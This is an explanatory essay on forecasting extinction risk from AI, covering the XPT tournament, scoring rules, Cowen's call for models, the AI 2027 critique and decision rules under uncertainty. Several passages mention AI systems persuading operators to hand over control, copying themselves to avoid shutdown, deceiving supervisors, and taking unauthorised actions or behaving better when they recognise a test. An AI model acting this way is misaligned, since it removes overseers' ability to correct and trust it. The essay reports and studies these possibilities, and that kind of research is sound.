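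Accuracy prizes work for questions with an answer by 2030, but forecasters can't wait until 2100 for a prize or collect one after human extinction. For later dates the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's answers. Participants gave their own probability and predicted what the experts and the superforecasters would say. For example, a forecaster might put the risk of extinction from AI at 5 per cent but expect the median superforecaster to say 0.5 per cent. If the median is actually 0.4 per cent, that prediction scores well regardless of what happens by 2100.

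In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor point out that reciprocal scoring assumes that careful work brings forecasters closer to the truth and that they have no easier way to guess what others will say. If both assumptions hold, the best way to predict the answers of a careful group is to work out the answer carefully oneself. They accept that reciprocal scoring did as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies, but doubt that the assumptions hold for AI, where extra effort turns up little new evidence. The published medians also give future participants an easy guess, so forecasters in a second tournament might agree more closely only because they had read the results of the first.

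Participants who were good at predicting others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of risk. Hadshar, who summarised the AI results with the institute, reports that the five AI experts with the best reciprocal scores put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for all the AI experts. This could mean that better forecasters see less danger, but the superforecasters may also have scored well because they know each other's views. They outscored the experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and they are a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

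### What the forecasters estimated

The table gives the medians for 2100. A catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 people are left.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on that risk | Experts' figure as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% | 6 |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | 8 |
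| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% | 2 |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 7 |
| Extinction from pandemics | 0.012% | 1.01% | 84 |

The superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophic pandemic at 1.8 per cent. The pandemic figures are weaker than the others because the institute left these questions out of the main tournament. Participants instead answered them in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons, and only seven specialists completed the second survey. Hadshar reports that the institute's funders were concerned about information hazards, and Williams explains that discussion and written arguments might have produced ideas useful to an attacker. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for tournaments of this kind, had already listed information hazards as an issue to manage.

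The AI experts disagreed with each other more than their median differed from the superforecasters'. A quarter of them put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.25 per cent or less, and a quarter put it at 12 per cent or more, 48 times as high. A quarter of the superforecasters put it at 1 per cent or more, so the two groups overlapped. Quoting only the AI experts' median of 3 per cent leaves out most of this disagreement and overlap.

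The forecasters' written arguments show how they reached their figures. For a natural pandemic that kills more than 1 per cent of humanity, teams usually started from a historical rate of 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year. Several teams noted that this rate implied a 20 to 24 per cent chance by 2100, and most forecasters then lowered their estimates because of modern medicine. They disagreed about the base rate for a nuclear catastrophe. Most who gave one said zero, because the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki fell far below the threshold, while others counted one or two hostile uses of nuclear weapons in 77 years. One team found that this choice could change the estimate by a factor of ten or more.

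Forecasters had nothing comparable to start from for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' arguments and found no quantitative models of what would happen once powerful AI existed. Participants speculated that AI might persuade the operators of critical systems to hand over control, or cool the planet to make computers run faster. Some of these ideas may be right, but the experts had no special data for turning them into a probability.

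### Why few minds changed

The organisers had hoped that months of argument would bring the two groups closer to agreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's views much. They find this puzzling if participants were updating their beliefs methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms their existing views, especially when they won't face an embarrassing result for decades. The participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones, and they overestimated how worried others were.

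A more mundane explanation is that the participants had too much to do. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was worried about AI, thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions. In an account quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, he says that he met nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, and that many superforecasters saw recent AI progress as another round of hype. He could not get them to look closely enough to understand why he disagreed.

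For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested in April and May 2023 whether a longer discussion of AI alone would do better. Eleven people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, took part over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the worried group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public had started paying to AI after the release of GPT-4, which they could have noticed without taking part.

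The two groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain their disagreement. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at almost all economically useful mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90 per cent for the sceptics and 88 per cent for the worried group. But they disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with median dates of 2045 for the worried group and 2450 for the sceptics. The sceptics saw a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group a 40 per cent chance, of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years. These included deep and lasting misery as well as extinction.

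Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers, known by 2030, would change their minds. In a hypothetical example from their report, a worried person puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent and the chance of some reassuring event at 20 per cent. If the event happens, the person's estimate of catastrophe falls to 6.2 per cent, and if it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7 per cent. The average of the two estimates, weighted by the probability of each outcome, is still 25 per cent, as it must be if the person's beliefs are consistent.

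One of the best cruxes was whether an independent evaluator would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, reducing it from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points for the median pair. The remaining disagreement came from different worldviews. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. This is the disagreement over reference classes described earlier, and weeks of discussion between people chosen for their skill and knowledge did little to resolve it.

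The researchers chose people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap in this study is weak evidence about opinion in general. But the study gives some reason to doubt that time and goodwill are enough to produce agreement.

### Can a track record settle the matter?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when two groups disagree about rare events, trusting the one with the better forecasting record fails because of the way forecasts are scored. The Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score under either rule is 0.

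| Forecast | Brier score if nothing happens | Log score if nothing happens | Brier score if it happens | Log score if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.0001 | −0.01 | 0.98 | −4.6 |
| 1 in a million | 10<sup>−12</sup> | −0.000001 | 1.00 | −13.8 |

When a rare event doesn't happen, a forecaster who gave it a 1 per cent chance scores almost as well as one who gave it a one in a million chance. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, with the probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, but the other never goes below 1 per cent. They calculate that each must make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, before there is a 95 per cent chance that the honest one has the better score. They conclude that nobody can detect a systematic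 overestimate of rare events from a track record.

The two differ on only one question in a hundred, and usually by very little. Averaged over all questions, the honest forecaster's advantage is about 0.000025 under the logarithmic score and 0.0000003 under the Brier score. Luck makes the score on a single question vary by about 0.5 and 0.2 respectively, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of questions. A full calculation shows that detecting the advantage would take about two billion forecasts under the logarithmic score and two trillion under the Brier score, so on these assumptions they were, if anything, too generous.

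The result depends heavily on the assumption that the two people forecast different sets of events. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck affects them equally and cancels, so about 100,000 questions are enough under either rule. Nearly all of those questions don't help tell the forecasters apart, because the two agree on every event with a probability above 1 per cent. If they answer only questions about rarer events, about 1,000 are enough.

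A large overestimate takes fewer questions to detect than a small one. Suppose a forecaster gives 1 per cent to events whose true probability is one in a million. By the rule of three, 300 independent questions of this kind without a single event would be strong evidence that 1 per cent is too high. Ruling out 3 per cent would take about 100 questions, and ruling out one in 10,000 would take about 30,000. The method is therefore impractical for the smallest probabilities, but it is too strong to call the errors most relevant to the XPT "undetectable".

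Their conclusion about AI still holds, for another reason. The questions in such a test would have to resemble extinction from AI closely enough for forecasting skill to carry over. A forecaster could be perfectly calibrated on coups, earthquakes and sovereign defaults and still be wrong by a factor of a hundred about AI. Asking more questions doesn't solve this problem, and neither does reciprocal scoring, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out.

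They also argue that the logarithmic score pushes uncertain forecasters upwards, because anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1 in 10, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. The best report under either rule is the average, 3.4 per cent, although the middle value is only 0.1 per cent. The scoring rule adds no bias here, because 3.4 per cent is how often such events would happen if the forecaster's beliefs were correct, which also makes it the right figure for a bet. However, someone who sees only the 3.4 per cent can't tell that almost all of it comes from the most pessimistic possibility.

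Forecasters have a reasonable case for continuing despite all this. Unlike an ordinary survey, the XPT made people spend months on the questions, explain their reasons and face objections. Hadshar reports some evidence that people with good reciprocal scores are also accurate in the short run, but little evidence about their accuracy over decades or on technical subjects such as AI. The tournament also recorded the reasoning in enough detail for critics to challenge it, which a bare opinion does not allow.

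### The first forecasts to be checked

By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
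| Score reached on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But one general advance probably caused all four, and counting them as a single result gives a ratio of only about 3 to 1.

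On climate technology, both groups expected faster progress than occurred. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost 3.50 dollars a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said 4.50, but it cost 7.50. Plants that remove CO<sub>2</sub> from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

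Some forecasts came true because little changed. Every group expected nine countries to have nuclear weapons in 2024, and nine did. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individual forecasters did no better than a formula that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Success on such questions is little help in spotting the rare occasion when a trend breaks.

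The institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about any of the long-term risks, so neither optimists nor pessimists can claim that better forecasters agree with them. In 2026 the institute added that recent benchmark results suggested the median expert was substantially underestimating AI progress.

These errors do not justify raising every estimate of the risk of extinction from AI in proportion. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to replace human labour cheaply had arrived by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. Judging by these answers, superforecasters who came to expect such AI would still give estimates well below the experts'. Most of the disagreement is about what powerful AI would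 do, and a test of mathematics provides almost no evidence on that. Faster progress does matter in one respect, because it leaves less time to make the technology safe.

### Who answers, and how the question is put

Several features of the XPT, including who took part, could have biased its forecasts up or down. The institute recruited partly through organisations that work on existential risk, and Williams warns that the tournament's biology experts are not a representative sample of their field. About 42 per cent of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts and a fifth of the superforecasters dropped out before the end.

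Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that selection inflates estimates of AI risk more widely. People often become AI researchers because they think AI will change the world, and people who fear catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Selection can also lower estimates. Superforecasters earned the title on short-range questions, where predicting that things will stay the same is usually right, so they may be slow to expect sudden change.

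The format of a question can matter more than who answers it. In a survey of the public alongside the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, put the risk of extinction about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. This looks like anchoring, the tendency to stay close to figures that a question brings to mind. A percentage suggests numbers from 1 to 99, while the odds format may have come with examples of very rare events. A member of the institute's staff expected the effect to be smaller among superforecasters and experts, who are more used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a tenfold shift would exceed the eightfold gap between those two groups on extinction from AI.

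Asking about a whole risk can also give a different answer from asking about its parts. The superforecasters' median for extinction from any cause by 2100 was 1 per cent, but their medians for AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and natural disasters add up to only 0.47 per cent. Medians don't have to add up exactly, and there may be other causes, but it is odd for unnamed causes to account for over half the total. Williams reports the same kind of mismatch among the biology experts, who gave higher figures than the superforecasters for deaths from pathogens overall but similar figures for laboratory leaks and biological weapons. The experts may have had some other route in mind, or they may have answered each question without considering the others.

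Someone then has to combine the estimates. If three people say 0.25, 3 and 12 per cent, the median is 3 per cent, the mean is 5.1 per cent and the geometric mean is 2.1 per cent. The institute reports medians, which stop one extreme answer from dominating but also ignore how high the highest answers are. On the 38 resolved questions, the median forecast was far more accurate than a typical individual's. Combining forecasts cancels errors that differ from person to person but not errors that everyone shares, and nearly everyone underestimated AI.

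Reducing one person's range to a single figure also loses information. In September 2026 the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving described turning a range of 10 to 90 per cent into 50 per cent. The midpoint is a sensible choice if a form allows only one number, but it hides the difference between someone that uncertain and someone with good evidence that the odds are even. One strong result might reasonably move the first person to 20 or 80 per cent and hardly move the second. For a lopsided range, the midpoint also depends on the scale used. Halfway between 0.1 and 10 per cent is about 5 per cent on a linear scale and 1 per cent on a logarithmic one.

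## Must there be a model before a risk is taken seriously?

Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI are still judgements, even when forecasters split them into steps or pool them in a tournament. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that people who rely on such judgements haven't yet made a scientific case. He said on the podcast EconTalk in May 2023 that he had asked many well-informed people for a mathematical model of how AI is supposed to end the world. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a forum post, quotes his comparison with COVID-19 and climate change, which have many models whose assumptions anyone can inspect and which researchers test against data. For AI and existential risk, he said, "there isn't a single model done" after some 20 years of serious discussion. He added that he wasn't dismissing any idea, only inviting worried people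 to publish models that others could discuss. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reprints the programme's summary, which says he finds worried people too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state over a risk that is far from certain.

Earlier that spring, Cowen had argued more broadly on his blog Marginal Revolution that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, since nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels foresaw what they would change. He wrote that long arguments about the future also drift towards pessimism, because it is easier to describe how things break than how they hold together. He called extinction from AI a distant possibility, like every other specific future, and concluded that "we should take the plunge".

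The two arguments are hard to reconcile. If nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of a radical technology, a model of extinction from AI and a forecast that all will be well would both be worthless. Publishing such a model would then not strengthen the case for taking the risk seriously.

### Is Cowen reading uncertainty as safety?

The blogger Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument and tried three.

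Perhaps Cowen meant that very few things could kill everyone, so the base rate is low. Alexander asks readers to imagine a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. There is no base rate for such an event, but nobody would conclude that the ship was harmless. For AI, the base rate depends on the reference class. Alexander counts about a hundred major inventions since agriculture that didn't kill humanity, but also about a dozen human ancestors that each wiped out a less intelligent predecessor.

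Or perhaps Cowen meant that extinction must be unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. But thinking of more things the aliens might want would not make the starship safer. The last version of the argument is that a claim without proof has a probability of zero. Alexander recalls that before anyone had studied whether the new coronavirus spread between people, some doctors said there was no evidence that it did.

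These replies are good answers to anyone who infers safety from ignorance. Alexander's own rule for complete ignorance is weaker. It is that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. But if the question is whether AI will kill everyone, take control and leave people alive, or do neither, someone equally ignorant would give each answer a third. The result depends on how one divides up the futures, which was his objection to counting scenarios. He doesn't use the rule for AI. After long thought he puts the chance of extinction at 33 per cent, but that figure has no published model behind it either.

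### Two attempts at a model

Some people who replied to Cowen's challenge thought that a model would be worse than none. One commenter on the forum post wrote that nobody knows which technical paths AI will take or what preferences a very capable system would have, so any mathematics would be a "pretense of knowledge". The modeller would have to assume the disputed premises, and the results would only restate them in more precise-looking numbers. Another commenter had written a small simulation in which AI systems at first become better aligned with human wishes, then much worse once they can deceive people better than people can supervise them. Whether that will happen is one of the things in dispute. The commenter sent the simulation to Cowen, and they agreed that it was interesting but not evidence.

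The MTAIR project (Modelling Transformative AI Risk) built a more elaborate model, which it describes in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Its core is Carlsmith's chain of six premises. Users set a probability for each premise with a slider, and the software multiplies them. The example in the guide gives a 0.37 per cent risk of existential catastrophe. The median among reviewers of Carlsmith's report is 9.15 per cent, about 25 times as high. A few reviewers have no result, because they were reluctant to accept Carlsmith's division into steps.

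The reviewers disagreed so much that the team fitted a probability distribution to their answers. On the fitted curve, about one expert in ten puts the risk above 17 per cent and one in twenty puts it above 27 per cent. Users can also enter a figure based on comparisons with other events, but they must judge how much weight to give it. If someone takes 9.15 per cent from the chain and 1 per cent from the comparisons, giving the chain three times as much weight produces a weighted average of 7.1 per cent, while reversing the weights produces 3.0 per cent.

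The MTAIR team hopes mainly to help opponents find out where they disagree. It doesn't present its output as a measurement, and concedes that a cost-benefit calculation based on the pooled reviews would hardly be credible. Its precedent is a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, California, in which a shared model led 20 of 22 organisations to agree on a plan after decades of deadlock. The parties to that dispute could at least study the platforms. MTAIR meets only half of Cowen's demand, because anyone can see its assumptions but nobody can test its result against data.

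In 2025 Cowen found an example of what can go wrong in the model published with AI 2027, a fictional account of very rapid AI progress. The model estimates when highly capable AI will arrive. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by the physicist who writes as titotal, criticises it in detail. One of the model's methods extrapolates the length of task that AI systems can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It gives about 40 per cent probability to a curve on which each doubling of that length takes less time than the one before.

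In a made-up example, the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 10 per cent less time. The total time for infinitely many doublings is then

6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6/(1 − 0.9) = 60 months

AI systems would therefore be able to complete tasks of any length within five years, whether they start from tasks that take a day or a nanosecond. Such a curve needs strong arguments, and titotal found few. The team gave about another 40 per cent to an "exponential" curve that also speeded up, because they assumed that AI would accelerate AI research. When titotal ran this acceleration backwards, it didn't match the team's own estimates for the present. Most seriously, titotal found that a simple curve with three parameters fitted the past equally well but gave drastically different forecasts.

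Cowen quoted these criticisms in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* (2025) and said the episode vindicated his demand for formal modelling and peer review. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* replied that titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of physics. People have to make decisions about AI anyway, and published estimates help them if the reasons are published too. The AI 2027 team had released an updated forecast shortly before the critique appeared, and titotal accepted that it dealt with some objections but not most.

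The episode supports Cowen's case for outside scrutiny more than his case for modelling. AI 2027 had a formal model, but the model was still fragile. Its flaws also concern when powerful AI will arrive, so they aren't evidence about whether such AI would be dangerous. According to Cato Institute's *AI must we act now*, Cowen himself signed a statement, along with hundreds of others, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years.

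### How the COVID-19 and climate models performed

Cowen's comparison assumes that models of COVID-19 and climate change have passed tests that AI arguments have not. The best evidence on the COVID-19 models comes from the US Forecast Hub, which collected weekly predictions from research groups, companies and individuals. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray et al., 2022) compared forecasts of weekly deaths from 27 models, made between April 2020 and October 2021, with a naive forecast that next week's deaths would equal last week's. The scoring rule favoured narrow prediction intervals but penalised those that missed the true number.

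Eighteen of the 27 models did better than the naive forecast. The ensemble, which combined all the others, did best, with 39 per cent less error. Its 95 per cent intervals contained the true number 90 per cent of the time. Three of the models had 95 per cent intervals that contained the true number less than half the time.

| How far ahead | Average error, compared with one week ahead |
|---|---|
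| 4 weeks | About 1.8 times as large |
| 20 weeks (two teams only) | 2.9 to 4 times as large |

The forecasts were least accurate when a hospital would most have needed them. Most of the extra error at long range came from forecasts that were too low, because the models didn't allow enough for a new wave. Even over a few weeks, they tended to predict too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. The models were still useful at four weeks, when 19 of them beat the naive forecast, which assumes no change. Only 11 did at one week, because the naive forecast loses accuracy even faster than the models do.

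*The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset* reports over 92 million predictions from 110 models by May 2022. This is a good record for short-range forecasting. But all the predictions concern one pandemic that had already begun when the hub opened, so they could not show whether anyone can estimate the chance of a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity.

Climate models have a longer record. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections, the earliest from 1970, with observed temperatures up to 2017. Ten were consistent with the observed warming, meaning that the 95 per cent interval for the difference included zero. Four projected too much warming and three too little.

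A projection can fail because the physics is wrong or because emissions turned out differently, and only the first is the climate model's fault. To separate them, Hausfather and colleagues divided the warming ΔT by the change ΔF in the heat trapped by human emissions, and scaled the result to a doubling of CO<sub>2</sub>, which traps an extra 3.7 watts per square metre:

implied response = 3.7 × ΔT/ΔF

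Suppose a model projected 0.9 °C of warming from an extra 2 watts per square metre, but the real increase was 1.2 watts and the world warmed by 0.54 °C. The projection was much too warm, but the warming per watt was the same in both cases, equivalent to about 1.7 °C for a doubling of CO2, so the model's physics was right. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

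The correction also showed that several models from the 1970s projected the right temperatures by luck, because two errors cancelled. The models left out the time the oceans take to warm, which made them too sensitive, and every influence except CO<sub>2</sub>, which made the push on the climate too weak. The overall result is still impressive, and the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report includes the comparison in *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*.

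None of this tests extreme warming. The world warmed by less than 1 °C between 1970 and 2017, and global temperature alone is a poor guide to ice sheets, ocean currents or famine. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projection out of their main analysis because ten years of data was too little to judge it.

Requiring a tested model of the catastrophe itself before taking a risk seriously would rule out extreme pandemics and extreme climate change as well as AI. Cowen's comparison is still partly right, because researchers have tested how diseases spread and how CO<sub>2</sub> warms the Earth, and arguments about the worst cases can build on those findings. Arguments about AI have far fewer tested findings to build on.

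### When the argument behind a number is wrong

Even a detailed calculation gives only the probability of a catastrophe if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed why this matters most for very small probabilities. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A report gives only P(X|A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose that probability is one in a billion. The argument looks solid but has a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and if it is flawed, the probability of the catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore adds one in a million to the risk, making the total about a thousand times the report's figure.

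A one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is probably too optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, and a sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11 per cent of their statistical results. Few of those errors would overturn a conclusion, but they show how often careful people make mistakes.

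Ord and colleagues suggest looking for flaws in three places: the background theory (T), the model built from it (M) and the calculation (C). The chance that all three hold is

P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If an argument depends on three factors, each 99.5 per cent likely to be right, it has about a 1.5 per cent chance of failing. In 1999 NASA had a sound theory of gravity but lost a Mars spacecraft because one program used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

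According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist told a conference in Oxford that the chance of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, was below 10<sup>−40</sup>. Suppose the chance that his argument is flawed is only one in a billion, and the risk of disaster if it is flawed is also one in a billion. The total risk would still be 10<sup>−18</sup>, or 10<sup>22</sup> times his figure. That would be small enough to ignore, but nobody can be sure enough of an argument to take 10<sup>−40</sup> as the actual chance of disaster.

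The same formula lowers very high estimates, as the made-up cases in the table show.

| The argument's figure | Chance it is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10% |
| 99% | 50% | 1% | 50% |
| 99% | 95% | 0.1% | 5% |

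Someone whose argument puts the chance of doom at 99 per cent, but who has an even chance of having made a mistake, should lower their estimate to about 50 per cent. A small chance of error hardly changes an estimate in the middle of the range.

The first two rows differ only in the risk that remains if the argument fails, but their answers differ by a factor of 500. That remaining risk is roughly what one would have believed without the argument, and it can't be calculated. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a model can't be used to estimate the chance that it is wrong, or the risk if it is. The formula is therefore more useful for exposing false precision than for estimating the risk.

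The last row shows that someone who is 95 per cent sure an argument for doom fails is still left with a 5 per cent risk, which seems to count against sceptics. But there must first be a reason to give the argument a 5 per cent chance of being sound. Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on a philosophy blog, objects to what it calls the nontrivial probability gambit, in which an advocate gives an implausible claim a small but noticeable probability, adds no substantial new evidence, and points out that the stakes make even 1 per cent alarming. Without such evidence, readers can reply that the probability is far below 1 per cent.

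Further arguments can reduce the doubt if they are independent. If two reassuring arguments each have a one in 1,000 chance of failing and share no assumptions, the chance that both fail is one in a million. If both rest on the same theory, the second reduces the doubt much less.

### Testing an argument without a model

People can test an argument about a danger before anyone has modelled the whole danger. The philosopher Huw Price describes the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). Six months before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned that the rubber seals might fail and kill the crew. The night before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for a delay. NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers, and all seven people on board died.

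NASA's managers had said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster per launch, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. The shuttle's 24 flights without losing a crew couldn't settle the disagreement, because such a run had a 79 per cent chance of happening even if the engineers were right. But the Thiokol team had named the part that would fail and the condition that would make it fail, so anyone could have tested their claim by chilling a seal.

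An argument is testable in this way if it describes a mechanism and its supporters state in advance which observations would count against it. Doctors didn't need an epidemic model to test whether the coronavirus could spread between people, because they could check whether patients had infected their contacts. AI researchers can test whether systems take unauthorised actions or behave better when they recognise a test, but not whether such a system would defeat every human attempt to stop it. Evidence of these behaviours makes that outcome more credible only to the extent that the outcome depends on them.

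Reassuring arguments should meet the same standard. A person who calls extinction from AI a distant possibility should be able to name a result that would make it seem more likely. Cowen names none in his post, and Alexander doesn't say what would change his estimate of 33 per cent.

### How to decide without a trusted probability

Price's main claim is that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people may ignore it. Hospitals accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so dangerous. Criminal courts, by contrast, let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Price takes commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on the risk people may ignore from a technology that might threaten the species. He concludes that anyone who wants to set aside the risk from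 AI needs an exceedingly strong case.

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on the other side, because people are using high estimates to argue for limits on freedom. The positions conflict less than they seem to, since evidence that justifies studying a danger may be far too weak to justify banning a technology. Three common rules for making such choices can give three different answers, as the table shows with a made-up case in which losses are in arbitrary units. Safeguards add 20 to the loss but roughly halve the damage if the technology proves dangerous. Stopping the technology brings a loss of 300 whether or not it is dangerous.

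| Choice | Loss if safe | Loss if dangerous | Expected loss at 1% risk | Expected loss at 10% risk | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | 0 | 1,000 | **10** | 100 | 1,000 | 700 |
| Add safeguards | 20 | 520 | 25 | **70** | 520 | **220** |
| Stop | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 | **300** | 300 |

Expected value weights each loss by its probability. By this measure, the best choice is to carry on if the risk is below 4 per cent, to add safeguards if it is between 4 and 56 per cent, and to stop if it is higher. Someone who doesn't know whether the risk is 1 or 10 per cent therefore can't tell whether to carry on or add safeguards.

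Worst-case precaution compares only the worst possible outcomes, regardless of their probability, so it leads to stopping a technology even if the chance of danger is one in a trillion. But the result depends on which disasters the analyst lists. If giving up the technology might leave people without a cure for some future plague, stopping has a terrible worst case too. Cowen's joke about fire is aimed at this kind of caution, since someone could always have objected that everything might burn.

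Minimax regret means making the choice with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more a choice loses than the best choice in the same circumstances. If the technology is dangerous, carrying on loses 700 more than stopping. If it is safe, stopping loses 300 more than carrying on. Adding safeguards has a regret of at most 220, so it wins. The rule also needs no probability and avoids both extremes, but, oddly, adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others wins. Suppose someone proposes a defence system that would lose 400 if the technology is safe and only 100 if it is dangerous. The largest regret for adding safeguards becomes 420, while the largest for stopping is 300, so stopping now wins.

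All three rules are sensitive to the size of the catastrophe. If the loss from carrying on is a million instead of 1,000, and safeguards still halve it, stopping is also the best choice under minimax regret, and under expected value whenever the risk is above about 0.06 per cent. Larger losses lower that threshold towards zero, and an infinite loss, as in the dismal theorem, removes it.

This is what philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If tiny probabilities count, anyone can justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster. The model uncertainty formula makes the problem worse, because it gives people a reason never to set a probability at exactly zero. Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but thinks it doesn't apply to AI, where leading researchers claim probabilities that are far from tiny. That reply works only if those claims have some support, which sceptics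 deny. Another safeguard is to count the unlikely disasters that could follow from each option. A remote chance that a technology will kill everyone can't settle whether to ban it if the ban carries a similar risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Before officials act on a probability, they must be able to explain it to those the policy would burden, such as companies that would have to stop releasing AI models openly. This is a strong objection to a ban based only on a survey median. It is a weaker defence of doing nothing, because permitting a dangerous technology also imposes risks on people who may reasonably object to it.

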